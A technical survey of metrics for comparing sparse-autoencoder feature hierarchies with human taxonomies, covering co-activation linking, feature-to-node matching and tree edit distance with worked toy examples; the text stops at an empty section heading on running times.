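# Tree-comparison metrics for scoring learned feature hierarchies against reference taxonomies

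## Feature dictionaries, feature trees and reference taxonomies

A tree-comparison metric gives a number for how closely two hierarchies agree. Biologists use such metrics on evolutionary trees, and computer scientists use them on parse trees and structured documents. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, have recently started using them too. They can now extract hierarchies of concepts from language and vision models, with general concepts such as *animal* above specific ones such as *dog*. They can check an extracted hierarchy by comparing it with a reference taxonomy, which is a hierarchy made by people.

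There is no standard way yet to score a learned feature hierarchy against a reference taxonomy. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found that evaluation had relied largely on illustrative examples, and that comparisons with a known hierarchy typically used small synthetic datasets. Several existing metrics could be used. Tree edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Robinson–Foulds distance compares the groups of leaves that the two trees form, and dendrogram purity measures how unmixed those groups are. Hierarchical precision and recall compare the nodes above each item, while lowest-common-ancestor agreement compares where two items' lines of ancestry meet. Because these metrics measure different things, which of several learned trees scores best can depend on the metric used.

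### What a sparse autoencoder learns

While a language model processes a text, each layer holds its intermediate result as an activation vector, a list of numbers that often runs to several thousand entries. The entries carry no labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that rewrites such a vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. In the notation of Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, it computes, for an activation vector $x$,

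$$f(x) = \sigma(W^e(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W^d f(x) + b.$$

The encoder matrix $W^e$ turns the vector, less a fixed offset $b$, into a long list $f(x)$ with one entry per direction. The function $\sigma$ sets most of those entries to zero and leaves none negative. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common "top-k" version, which keeps only the $k$ largest entries. The columns of the decoder matrix $W^d$ are the directions themselves, and the decoder adds them up, each weighted by its entry in $f(x)$. Training adjusts the matrices until the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ in squared distance, without specifying which concepts the directions should represent.

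The directions usually far outnumber the entries of the vector. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 directions on two embedding models. These models turn a whole text into a single vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. Each text could use 32 to 128 directions, depending on the autoencoder's size.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is the set of all directions it has learned. A feature is one of these directions together with the inputs on which it is active, meaning that its entry in $f(x)$ is above zero. To interpret a feature, a researcher or another language model reads the inputs on which it is most strongly active. If these are all sentences about dogs, the feature gets the label *dog*, but this label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

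### Why features differ in generality

Human concepts are nested. Corgis and greyhounds are both dogs, so a text about either is also about dogs. The standard training objective has no term for this nesting. It rewards accurate reconstruction from few active directions, and how the dictionary represents a general concept and its special cases depends on how many directions are available for them.

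The best-known result is feature splitting, in which several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace a broad feature in a small one. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for punctuation marks that splits into features for periods, commas and question marks. Peng and colleagues explain the effect with three concepts, *pet*, *dog* and *cat*. If the dictionary has room for only one direction, the best choice is a blend that is active on every pet. With room for two, the best choice is one direction for pet-plus-dog and another for pet-plus-cat, so no feature is active on pets in general. With room for three, the dictionary can again include a general feature, alongside the two specific ones.

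Peng and colleagues observed this sequence in real dictionaries, using features for the first letters of English words. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature was active on at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, those starting with *ah*, *ab*, *ap* and *as*. At 2,048 features, the nearest equivalent was still active on every *ah* word but on only 24% of the *ab* words, 34% of the *ap* words and 39% of the *as* words. Those three groups now had features of their own. At 131,072 features, a general *a* feature was again active on at least 93% of each group, alongside the specific features. The drop in coverage at the middle size disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active directions per input as the largest one. So a tree can lack general nodes because of a training setting, even when the underlying model represents the general concept.

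Feature absorption is a subtler fault, in which a general feature fails to activate on cases that a more specific feature has taken over. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, illustrates it with pigs and mammals. Every pig is a mammal, so an input about pigs ought to activate both a pig feature and a mammal feature. The autoencoder can activate just one by folding the mammal direction into the pig direction, which leaves a feature for pigs and a feature for mammals except pigs. The exceptions can be hard to predict, as in another example where a feature for words that start with S is active on 95% of them but fails on an arbitrary 5%.

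Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, reproduced the fault in a toy model where they knew the true features. Feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, as pig occurs only with mammal, and two further features were independent. The trained autoencoder's unit for feature 0 was active only when feature 1 was absent, and its unit for feature 1 was a mixture of the two features' directions. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this set-up, so longer training should not be expected to remove it.

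Grandien and colleagues found a milder variant that they named soft absorption, in which parent features stay active beside their children but weaken as the child grows stronger.

### From a dictionary to a tree

A standard feature dictionary is an unordered set, so links between features have to be added separately. In a feature tree, each feature has at most one parent, which is meant to be more general than its child. A feature graph is a directed acyclic graph, so a feature can have several parents, but following the links never leads back to the same feature.

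One way to get the links is to look for them after training. If *dog* is a special case of *mammal*, the mammal feature should be active whenever the dog feature is, and the reverse should fail often. Conditional co-activation measures this. For a candidate parent $p$ and child $c$,

$$C(p \mid c) = \frac{\text{number of inputs on which } p \text{ and } c \text{ are both active}}{\text{number of inputs on which } c \text{ is active}}.$$

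A link goes in where the value reaches a chosen threshold. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, a system for explaining vision models, weight each input by the child's strength on it, $a_c(x)$, so that faint activations count for less:

$$C_w(p \mid c) = \frac{\sum_{x:\ p \text{ and } c \text{ active}} a_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\ c \text{ active}} a_c(x)}.$$

Suppose that on four inputs the dog feature has strengths 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the mammal feature has strengths 4, 4, 2 and 0. The plain value is 3/4 = 0.75, and the weighted value is (5 + 3 + 1)/(5 + 3 + 1 + 1) = 9/10 = 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, the weighted formula makes mammal the parent of dog, but the plain formula does not. If the mammal feature is also active on 17 inputs where the dog feature is inactive, the plain value in the other direction is 3/20 = 0.15, which is too low to make dog the parent of mammal.

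Masked cosine similarity is an alternative. It takes the strengths of both features on only those inputs where the child is active and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{MCS}(p, c) = \frac{\sum a_p(x)\,a_c(x)}{\sqrt{\sum a_p(x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum a_c(x)^2}}, \qquad \text{summing over } x \text{ with } a_c(x) > 0.$$

For the same four inputs, the numerator is 20 + 12 + 2 + 0 = 34 and both square roots equal 6, which gives 34/36, or about 0.94. The parent's strength now matters too, whereas co-activation treats the parent only as active or inactive.

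Grandien and colleagues computed weighted co-activations over 500,000 images and first discarded every feature active on fewer than 20 of them, since a proportion estimated from so few cases is unreliable. They linked the remaining features at a threshold of 0.9, then removed top-level features with fewer than five descendants and features with implausibly many children. Last, they deleted each direct link that a longer path already implied. For example, if *animal* leads to *mammal* and *mammal* to *dog*, the direct link from *animal* to *dog* is removed. All of these choices change the size or shape of the result before any metric is applied. The result is a graph rather than a tree, because several features can clear the threshold for the same child. Keeping only the highest-scoring parent of each feature would turn it into a tree.

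Co-activation alone also produces false parents. Cao and colleagues studied a feature that was active on a fifth of all test tokens (words or pieces of words) and in which they could find no meaning. By the co-activation rule, it was a perfect parent for most of the interpretable features. A feature for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", acquired a child that was active on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was also faintly active on those words. For images, co-activation also depends on what counts as one input. Cows and fields often appear in the same photograph, so Wittenmayer and colleagues counted co-activation within small patches, which mostly separate a cow from the grass behind it.

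The other way is to build the links into the dictionary during training. Muchane and colleagues give each general feature its own small autoencoder, which runs only when that feature is active. Luo and colleagues train a series of increasingly large dictionaries and repeatedly reassign each feature to the most similar feature in the next coarser one, leaving the worst-fitting fifth without a parent. Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE switches off a child feature whenever its parent is inactive. When training enforces a link this way, its conditional co-activation is 1 by construction, so a high value is not evidence that the link makes sense.

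In *TaxoSAE*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a human taxonomy into the training, with one autoencoder for each level of a small animal hierarchy. Scoring the result against that same hierarchy would show whether the training worked, but not what hierarchy the model had formed by itself.

### Reference taxonomies

WordNet is the most general of the human-made hierarchies in use. This lexical database, begun at Princeton University in the 1980s, groups English words into about 120,000 sets of synonyms and links each set to more general and more specific ones. *Dog*, for example, leads up through *canine* and *carnivore* to *mammal* and *animal*. WordNet is not strictly a tree, because a set can have more than one parent, as *dog* does with *canine* and *domestic animal*.

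ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, takes its classes and the links between them from WordNet. Grandien and colleagues used the hierarchy over its 1,000-class version to check some of their scores, which need no human labels. They used class membership in place of feature activity and found that in 94% of parent–child pairs, images of the child class resembled one another more than images of the parent class did. This result supports their measure of specificity, but the check did not involve comparing a learned tree with ImageNet's.

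The Backbone Taxonomy of the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international body that pools records of species, is a reference taxonomy for living things. Peng and colleagues took from it the 123,495 species that have an English common name, along with their kingdom, phylum, class, order, family and genus. After dropping categories with fewer than 100 species, they had 4 kingdoms, 12 phyla, 33 classes, 131 orders, 276 families and 43 genera. For each category, they searched for the feature that best picked out its members. This shows which taxonomy nodes have a counterpart in the dictionary, but not whether the links between those features match the links in the taxonomy.

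The GBIF hierarchy does not have an entry at every rank for every species. *CrypticBio* (2025), a dataset of easily confused species, drew on GBIF observation records with eleven levels, many of them often empty, and kept only the six from kingdom to genus. Even those six have gaps. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) reports that the GBIF backbone places turtles, crocodiles, and the lizards and snakes directly at the rank of class, which leaves the order column blank for every reptile. The path down to a snake is therefore one step shorter than the path down to a dog. The backbone also has no single accepted node for reptiles, so a feature active on all reptiles and nothing else would have no exact counterpart in this reference, even though most people would consider it excellent.

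### The four example trees

Real taxonomies are too big for hand calculation, so the example here is a toy reference tree with 15 nodes. Its root, the node with nothing above it, is *Animal*. Its eight leaves, the nodes with nothing below them, are all three steps below the root.

- animal
  - mammal
    - carnivore
      - dog
      - cat
    - hoofed animal
      - horse
      - cow
  - bird
    - songbird
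      - sparrow
      - robin
    - raptor
      - eagle
      - hawk

Three hypothetical dictionaries each yield a feature tree with one kind of fault. In all three, every feature that exists corresponds exactly to the taxonomy node of the same name. This generous assumption keeps structural errors separate from labelling errors.

The shallow tree lacks the four middle nodes. Its 11 nodes include every leaf, and each leaf is on the correct side of the split between mammals and birds. A dictionary that learned broad and narrow features but none in between would produce a tree like this.

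- animal
  - mammal
    - dog
    - cat
    - horse
    - cow
  - bird
    - sparrow
    - robin
    - eagle
    - hawk

The misplaced-leaf tree has all 15 nodes but one wrong link, which puts *dog* under *raptor*. A chance co-activation, like the kind that joined party names to times of day, could produce this error.

- animal
  - mammal
    - carnivore
      - cat
    - hoofed animal
      - horse
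      - cow
  - bird
    - songbird
      - sparrow
      - robin
    - raptor
      - eagle
      - hawk
      - dog

The incomplete tree lacks the leaves *horse* and *robin*, perhaps because the dictionary never learned them or because filtering removed them for being too rare. Its other 13 nodes are in the right places, but *hoofed animal* and *songbird* have only one child each.

- animal
  - mammal
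    - carnivore
      - dog
      - cat
    - hoofed animal
      - cow
  - bird
    - songbird
      - sparrow
    - raptor
      - eagle
      - hawk

Which of the three is best depends on the use. Someone who wants to steer a model by switching off everything under *bird* might mind the misplaced dog most, while someone cataloguing what the model knows might mind the missing horse and robin more. Each metric's formula determines how it ranks the three, and four questions help explain that ranking.

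1. What does the metric do with partial matches? Outside the toy example a feature seldom coincides with a taxonomy node. A mammal feature that has lost its dogs to absorption is still mostly a mammal feature, and a metric may accept it, reject it or give it a fraction of the credit.
2. What happens to unmatched nodes? These are features with no counterpart in the taxonomy, and taxonomy nodes with no feature. A metric can charge for both, charge for one kind only, or drop them before the comparison starts, and the incomplete tree's result depends on which.
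3. How does it treat differing depths? *Dog* lies three steps below *animal* in the reference tree and two steps below it in the shallow tree, although everything the shallow tree implies about dogs is true.
4. Can it handle multiple inheritance, where a node has more than one direct parent? WordNet's *dog* has two, and features in a graph built from co-activations can have several. Some of the definitions assume that exactly one path leads from the root to each node, and they need repair before they apply at all.

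## Matching learned features to taxonomy nodes

Features in a real dictionary have numbers instead of names, and few fit a taxonomy node as exactly as those in the example trees. Before using any metric to compare a learned tree with a taxonomy, a researcher needs to decide which feature stands for which node. This assignment is called a node matching, and the method used to make it can by itself determine the result.

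In *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) avoid having to match features to nodes by building their dictionary from WordNet. Each entry is the difference between a node's embedding and its parent's, so its meaning is known from the start. Features learned by a sparse autoencoder have to be matched to nodes after training.

### Scoring a feature against a concept

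The usual method compares the inputs on which a feature is active with the inputs that people have labelled with the concept. True positives (TP) are labelled inputs on which the feature is active. False positives (FP) are inputs on which it is active without the label, and false negatives (FN) are labelled inputs on which it is silent. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

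F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is high only when both are.

A mammal feature that misses dogs because of absorption might be active on every cat, horse and cow and on nothing else. With 100 inputs for each of the four mammals, TP = 300, FP = 0 and FN = 100. Precision is 300/300 = 1, recall is 300/400 = 0.75, and F1 is 600/700, or about 0.86.

These values depend on the mix of inputs as well as on the feature. If 700 of 1,000 mammal inputs showed dogs, the same feature would have a recall of 0.3 and an F1 of 600/1,300, or about 0.46.

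Neither precision nor recall alone is enough to identify the right level of a hierarchy. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Their example neuron is active only on the pets. It has perfect recall as a detector of *dog*, *cat* or *pet*, and perfect precision as a detector of *pet* or *animal*. (They swap the two terms because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.) F1 is highest for the correct concept, *pet*, at 1, compared with 0.8 for *dog*, 0.67 for *animal* and 0.5 for *cat*.

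They also ran sanity checks on 18 measures. One check deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and another makes it too broad. A sound measure's score should drop in both cases. Only five passed: F1, intersection over union, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve.

Intersection over union divides the true positives by all inputs that have the label, activate the feature, or both. For the mammal feature without dogs, it is 300/400 = 0.75. It ranks candidates in the same order as F1, but its scores are lower, so this feature would pass a cut-off of 0.8 under F1 and fail it under intersection over union.

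### Activation thresholds and match cut-offs

F1 and Jaccard overlap both require deciding whether a feature is active on each example, and counting any strength above zero is not always the best criterion. Suppose the mammal feature is active on 600 mammals, misses 100 dogs, and is faintly active on 100 birds. Counting every positive strength gives a Jaccard overlap of 600/(600 + 100 + 100) = 0.75. A threshold just high enough to exclude the birds raises it to 600/(600 + 100) = 0.86.

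For each concept, Peng and colleagues try every feature, using each positive strength the feature takes in one part of the data as a threshold. They keep the combination of feature and threshold with the highest F1, then compute F1 again on the held-out part, because a search through 131,072 features at many thresholds will produce some good fits by luck.

Larger dictionaries keep some advantage even on held-out data. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that even autoencoders with random weights match human concepts better as their dictionaries grow. They therefore subtract the random-weight score from the trained score before comparing dictionary sizes.

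The cut-off, which is chosen separately, turns the graded F1 into a match or a non-match. The mammal feature without dogs matches the taxonomy's *mammal* node at a cut-off of 0.8, but at 0.9 the node has no counterpart and a tree metric will treat it as missing. With perfect precision, F1 exceeds 0.9 only if recall exceeds 0.82, whereas a recall of 0.43 is enough for F1 to exceed 0.6.

A low cut-off can hide the faults that a tree metric should detect. In the shallow tree, no feature corresponds to *carnivore*. But if the eight animals are equally common, the mammal feature has an F1 of 0.67 for *carnivore*, because it covers all carnivores and half of its inputs are carnivores. The same holds for the other three missing middle nodes. In the incomplete tree, the hoofed-animal feature also has an F1 of 0.67 for the missing *horse*, as does the songbird feature for the missing *robin*. The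 counts below are the number of taxonomy nodes, out of 15, that have a counterpart if one feature may match several nodes.

| Tree | Features | Matched at F1 above 0.6 | Matched at F1 above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| Misplaced-leaf | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Incomplete | 13 | 15 | 13 |

With a matching cut-off of 0.6, all three dictionaries look complete. At 0.7, the shallow tree has four unmatched nodes and the incomplete tree has two. The lower cut-off also leaves ties. In the shallow tree, the dog and cat features also reach 0.67 for *carnivore*, so an arbitrary choice determines whether *carnivore* is matched to the same feature as *mammal* or as *dog*.

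Raising the cut-off also excludes more of the features that sparse autoencoders learn. In *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial data with known features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that the best type of sparse autoencoder peaked at a mean F1 of about 0.88, while classifiers trained directly on labelled data reached 0.97. A cut-off of 0.9 would therefore reject a typical feature from even the best autoencoders, although the data contain a clean direction for every concept.

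Some tree metrics can use the graded score instead of a binary match. Tree edit distance can apply a smaller penalty for relabelling a near match, and some generalizations of Robinson–Foulds distance allow partial matches between clusters.

### One-to-one assignment

Matching each feature to at most one node prevents the double counting in the table. With this rule, the shallow tree has 11 matched nodes and the incomplete tree has 13, even at a cut-off of 0.6. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score.

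The highest total can still give a single node a poor partner. Suppose a taxonomy has only two nodes, *mammal* and *hoofed animal*, and a dictionary has two features, the mammal feature without dogs and a feature for carnivores. The F1 scores are:

| | *mammal* | *hoofed animal* |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals except dogs | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Carnivores | 0.67 | 0 |

Pairing the first feature with *mammal* leaves the carnivore feature with *hoofed animal*, for a total of 0.86. The algorithm chooses the other pairing, which totals 1.47, and so matches the carnivore feature to *mammal* and the first feature, which covers three of the four mammals, to *hoofed animal*. The carnivore feature does not activate on horses or cows, so a tree built from co-activations would not place it above the first feature. The comparison would show a missing link between *mammal* and *hoofed animal* that results entirely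 from the matching. Adding a *carnivore* node to the taxonomy fixes this, because the carnivore feature fits that node perfectly and leaves *mammal* for the first feature.

A stricter variant accepts a pair only if neither partner has another candidate above the cut-off. Peng and colleagues use it as a check when matching features between two dictionaries. It removes ambiguous pairs, but lowering the cut-off can even reduce the number of matches, because more candidates then qualify.

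### Split concepts and mixed features

One concept may be spread over several features. For example, the mammal feature that excludes dogs and a separate dog feature together cover *mammal* perfectly. Klotz and colleagues designed a matching procedure for such cases. It first selects the feature that best fits the concept's labels, then repeatedly adds the feature that best fits the inputs not yet covered, until another addition would no longer raise F1. The group counts as active whenever any member is active. For *mammal*, the first feature scores 0.86, and adding the dog feature raises the score to 1.

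They applied this to dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features, trained on an image model's internal representations of photographs, with groups of at most three features. Groups consistently matched the human labels better than single features. The matching rule also affected which dictionary size looked best. On photographs of birds, the score of one type of autoencoder (JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature) dipped early and then improved up to the largest size when groups were allowed. With single-feature matching, its score slowly declined as the dictionary grew.

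A better match does not guarantee that the features track the concept. Klotz and colleagues also edited photographs to change one attribute, such as the pattern on a bird's breast, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. For top-k autoencoders on the bird data, the matching score kept rising as the number of features increased to 2,048, but the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply.

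Matching a node to a group of features also makes trees harder to score, because a group has no single position in the tree. If a dictionary lacks a mammal feature but has perfect features for *carnivore* and *hoofed animal*, the two together match *mammal* with an F1 of 1, so the matching adds a *mammal* node that the learned tree does not contain.

The opposite case is a feature that covers two concepts. A feature active on all dogs and all eagles, and on nothing else, has an F1 of 0.67 for *dog*, 0.67 for *eagle* and 0.4 for *animal*. Free matching at a cut-off of 0.6 assigns it to both leaves, although they lie on opposite sides of the tree. One-to-one matching assigns it to one leaf and may leave the other without a counterpart. Sometimes a human concept instead combines things that the model represents separately. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives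 the example of the letter L, which a model might represent with one feature for the capital and another for the lower-case form.

### Matching by direction

Another method compares a feature's direction with the concept's direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On artificial data the true directions are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair them one-to-one with the learned directions by the Hungarian algorithm and average the result:

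$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |w_j \cdot d_i|,$$

where $L$ is the number of learned directions $w_j$ and $N$ the number of true directions $d_i$, all of length 1.

The same fault can lower one feature's cosine similarity and a different feature's F1. Suppose the true directions for *mammal* and *dog* are perpendicular, and absorption has made the dog feature an equal mix of the two. The mammal feature still points exactly in the mammal direction, so its cosine is 1, but its F1 is 0.86 because it doesn't activate on dogs. The dog feature activates on exactly the right inputs, so its F1 is 1, but its cosine with the true dog direction is only 0.71.

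The features for the letter *a* show the same divergence in a real model. Peng and colleagues expressed the directions in smaller dictionaries as mixtures of those in the largest one. The general *a* direction had a weight of 0.91 in the best *a* feature at 512 features and 0.92 at 2,048, so cosine similarity would have barely changed. Yet the feature in the 2,048-feature dictionary no longer activated on most words starting with *ab*, *ap* and *as*.

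On artificial data, cosine similarity and F1 can move in opposite directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths of the true features more variable, cosine similarity rose and F1 fell for every type of autoencoder. Strong activations made the feature directions easier to learn, but weak activations were hard to tell from noise.

The assignment rule may also affect how autoencoders rank. With one-to-one pairing, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries so that the first few features must work without the rest, recovered features best. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same benchmark but took the highest cosine similarity for each true feature, so one learned feature could match several true ones. Matryoshka autoencoders came last of four types, scoring 0.38 against 0.83 for top-k autoencoders when each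 used 100 active features. The training settings also differed, so the assignment rule may explain only part of the reversal.

The true concept directions in a real language model are unknown, so researchers often use linear probes as a substitute. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to separate inputs that have a concept from inputs that lack it, and its weights form a direction. Cao and colleagues used probes to check the meaningless feature that had appeared to be a parent of many others. They trained each probe on the inputs of a supposed child and compared the resulting direction with both the child and the parent. The false parent had a notably low cosine with its children's probe directions, which revealed an error that co-activation had missed. Matching features to a taxonomy would instead require probes trained on human labels.

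### Matching by written label

If each feature has a written label, a language model or a text embedding can compare that label with the names in the taxonomy. This requires no labelled inputs, but any error in the label carries over into the match. In the procedure that Chanin examined, one language model labels a feature, and a second uses the label to predict whether the feature will be active on new examples. These predictions scored 0.84 on average for one dictionary of about 65,000 features. A label can also omit exceptions to what a feature detects. The mammal feature without dogs would probably get the label *mammal* and match the taxonomy node perfectly, because its strongest inputs are all mammals.

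*End-to-End Ontology Learning with Large Language Models* (Lo, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares matching rules for concept hierarchies generated by a language model. It scores links, and a link counts as correct if both of its ends match. Literal matching requires identical wording, so a synonym counts as an error. Fuzzy matching accepts two labels if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.436. This is the median for synonym pairs in WordNet, so about half of those pairs would fail.

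Fuzzy matching can also be too lenient. Suppose the reference has one link, from *animal* to *dog*, and the learned tree has two, from *animal* to *dog* and from *animal* to *hound*. If *hound* is close enough to *dog*, both learned links match the single reference link, and precision and recall are both 1. Lo and colleagues' continuous version matches links one-to-one and scores each pair by the lower of its two label similarities. Only one learned link can match, so precision falls to 1/2 and F1 to 0.67.

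### The ImageNet hierarchy

Matching can also start from the feature. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, list the ImageNet classes on which a feature is active and find their lowest common ancestor in WordNet. Coverage is the share of the classes below that ancestor on which the feature is active:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{classes on which the feature is active}}{\text{classes below their lowest common ancestor}}.$$

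A second number, the height, is the average distance from the classes up to the ancestor. It indicates how general the feature is. The mammal feature without dogs gets the node *mammal*, a coverage of 3/4 and a height of 2.

They trained one autoencoder with 12,288 features on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, a vision model. At layer 24 most features were active on a single class or on many unrelated ones. One exception covered seven kinds of bird, with a coverage of 0.119. At layer 36, 90 features had a coverage of 1 and were active on more than one class. Their concepts included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and the group of sharks and rays. (The discussion in the paper attributes stronger alignment to early layers, but the measurements point to the later ones.)

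These 90 features are less than 1% of the dictionary, and they may match fewer than 90 nodes, since two features can share a node. They are still strong evidence that the dictionary contains some general concepts, because a feature with a coverage of 1 is active on every class under its node. A feature for one class always has a coverage of 1, so Olson and colleagues counted only features with several classes. The measure is less reliable for imperfect features, because one stray class can move the match far up the taxonomy. For example, a feature active on all four mammals and on sparrows has an F1 of 0.89 for *mammal*, but its lowest common ancestor is *animal*, with a coverage of 5/8.

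### Letters, cities and species

Peng and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether dictionaries contain the nodes of a human hierarchy. They searched for the best feature and threshold in dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, for each of two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They kept only concepts with at least 100 examples.

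- The spelling hierarchy came from the 200,000 most frequent English words. It had 26 first letters as parents and 216 two-letter beginnings as children.
- The geographic hierarchy came from 69,182 cities, with 6 continents above 87 countries. They embedded each city's name within a question about its country or continent, because with the bare names no dictionary size could reliably detect the continent.
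- The species hierarchy was their selection from the GBIF taxonomy, 499 categories in all. The inputs were scientific and common names, so species with more names counted more.

At every level of all three hierarchies, mean F1 was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 features. Larger dictionaries therefore gained specific concepts without losing general ones. Peng and colleagues also counted the parent–child pairs in which both concepts had an F1 above 0.6 and matched different features. This count rose with dictionary size.

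On the Gemini model, F1 for the parent *a* fell as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes, and several other letters showed the same pattern. The dip for *a* disappeared with a uniform limit of 128 active features per text, instead of 32 in the four smallest dictionaries and 64 in the next three. Peng and colleagues concluded that too tight a limit may be the main cause of splitting. This is plausible, but they raised the limit only at 512, 4,096 and 32,768 features, and not at 2,048, where the *a* feature had its gaps.

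Even the count of parent–child pairs measures node matches rather than tree structure, because it takes its links from the human hierarchy and does not check whether the two features are related in the dictionary. In a taxonomy with *dog* directly below *mammal*, the mammal feature that excludes dogs (F1 0.86) and a perfect dog feature would count as a recovered pair. A tree built from co-activations would not link them, because they are never active on the same input and their conditional co-activation is therefore 0.

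Peng and colleagues separately extracted 114,762 parent–child links from co-activations in the largest Gemini dictionary, some of which form a path from music through jazz to John Coltrane. They illustrated the links with selected branches on food and music but did not score them against a reference taxonomy.

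## Tree edit distance

Once features have been matched to taxonomy nodes, the most direct way to compare the two trees is to count repairs. Tree edit distance is the lowest total cost of a sequence of edits that turns one tree into the other. Tai introduced it in 1979, as Akmal and Jin (2021) recount in *Faster Algorithms for Bounded Tree Edit Distance*, to extend the edit distance between strings, which counts the letters to insert, delete or replace. There are three kinds of edit:

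- Relabelling changes the name of a node.
- Deletion removes a node and attaches its children to its parent.
- Insertion is the reverse of deletion. It adds a leaf, or puts a new node between a parent and some of its children.

In the simplest version every edit costs 1. Paaßen (2018), in *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing*, gives the general form, in which a cost function $c$ sets the price of each edit:

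$$d(A,B) = \min_{S\,:\,A \to B}\ \sum_{e \in S} c(e).$$

Here $S$ ranges over all sequences of edits that turn tree $A$ into tree $B$. When scoring a feature tree, $A$ is the learned tree and $B$ is the reference taxonomy. Each matched feature has the name of its taxonomy node, and each unmatched feature has a name that is not in the taxonomy.

The shallow tree needs four insertions, one for each missing middle node. Fewer edits would not be enough, because each edit changes the number of nodes by at most one and the tree is four nodes short. The misplaced-leaf tree needs two edits, deleting *dog* under *raptor* and inserting it under *carnivore*. One edit would not be enough, because the tree already has 15 nodes, so the edit would have to be a relabelling, which leaves the shape unchanged. The incomplete tree needs two insertions, *horse* and *robin*.

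Raw distances are hard to compare across trees of different sizes. In *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021), Zhong, Wan and colleagues compare logical formulas written as trees. They point out that a distance of 5 is large for trees of 10 nodes but small for trees of 1,000, so they divide the distance by the total number of nodes in both trees.

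| Tree | Nodes | Edit distance | Divided by total nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 11 | 4 | 4/26 = 0.154 |
| Misplaced-leaf | 15 | 2 | 2/30 = 0.067 |
| Incomplete | 13 | 2 | 2/28 = 0.071 |

Normalization breaks the tie between the last two trees only because the incomplete tree has fewer nodes. Dividing by the size of the reference tree alone would leave them tied at 2/15 = 0.133. When every learned tree is scored against the same taxonomy, the raw distances can be compared directly, and a ranking that depends on the choice of denominator is weak evidence.

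### The Zhang–Shasha recursion

There are too many edit sequences to try them all. In 1989, Zhang and Shasha published a practical algorithm for ordered trees, in which siblings have a fixed left-to-right order. The algorithm compares forests, meaning rows of trees, because deleting a root can leave several trees side by side.

Let $v$ be the root of the last tree in forest $F$, and $w$ the root of the last tree in forest $G$. Write $F - v$ for the forest after deleting $v$, $F_v$ for the forest below $v$, and $F \setminus T_v$ for what remains after removing $v$ and everything below it. At unit cost,

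$$d(F,G) = \min \begin{cases} d(F - v,\ G) + 1 \\ d(F,\ G - w) + 1 \\ d(F_v,\ G_w) + d(F \setminus T_v,\ G \setminus T_w) + \delta(v,w), \end{cases}$$

where $\delta(v,w)$ is 0 if the two nodes have the same name and 1 otherwise. The distance from any forest to an empty one is its number of nodes.

In one fragment of the example, the shallow tree has *dog* and *cat* side by side, and the reference tree has *carnivore* above them. So $F$ is the row *dog*, *cat*, and $G$ is a single tree with *carnivore* at its root. The last roots are *cat* in $F$ and *carnivore* in $G$, which leaves three options.

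- Delete *cat* from $F$, at a cost of 1. That leaves *dog* against a tree of three nodes, which takes two more edits, for a total of 3.
- Delete *carnivore* from $G$, at a cost of 1. This is the same as inserting it into $F$. Both forests now consist of *dog* and *cat*, so the total is 1.
- Pair *cat* with *carnivore*, at a cost of 1 for the relabelling. Nothing lies below *cat* in $F$ while two leaves lie below *carnivore* in $G$, which costs 2. The *dog* to the left of *cat* in $F$ has nothing to pair with, which costs 1. The total is 4.

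The distance is the smallest of these, 1. The algorithm stores the answer for each pair of smaller forests, so it solves each pair only once.

### Running times

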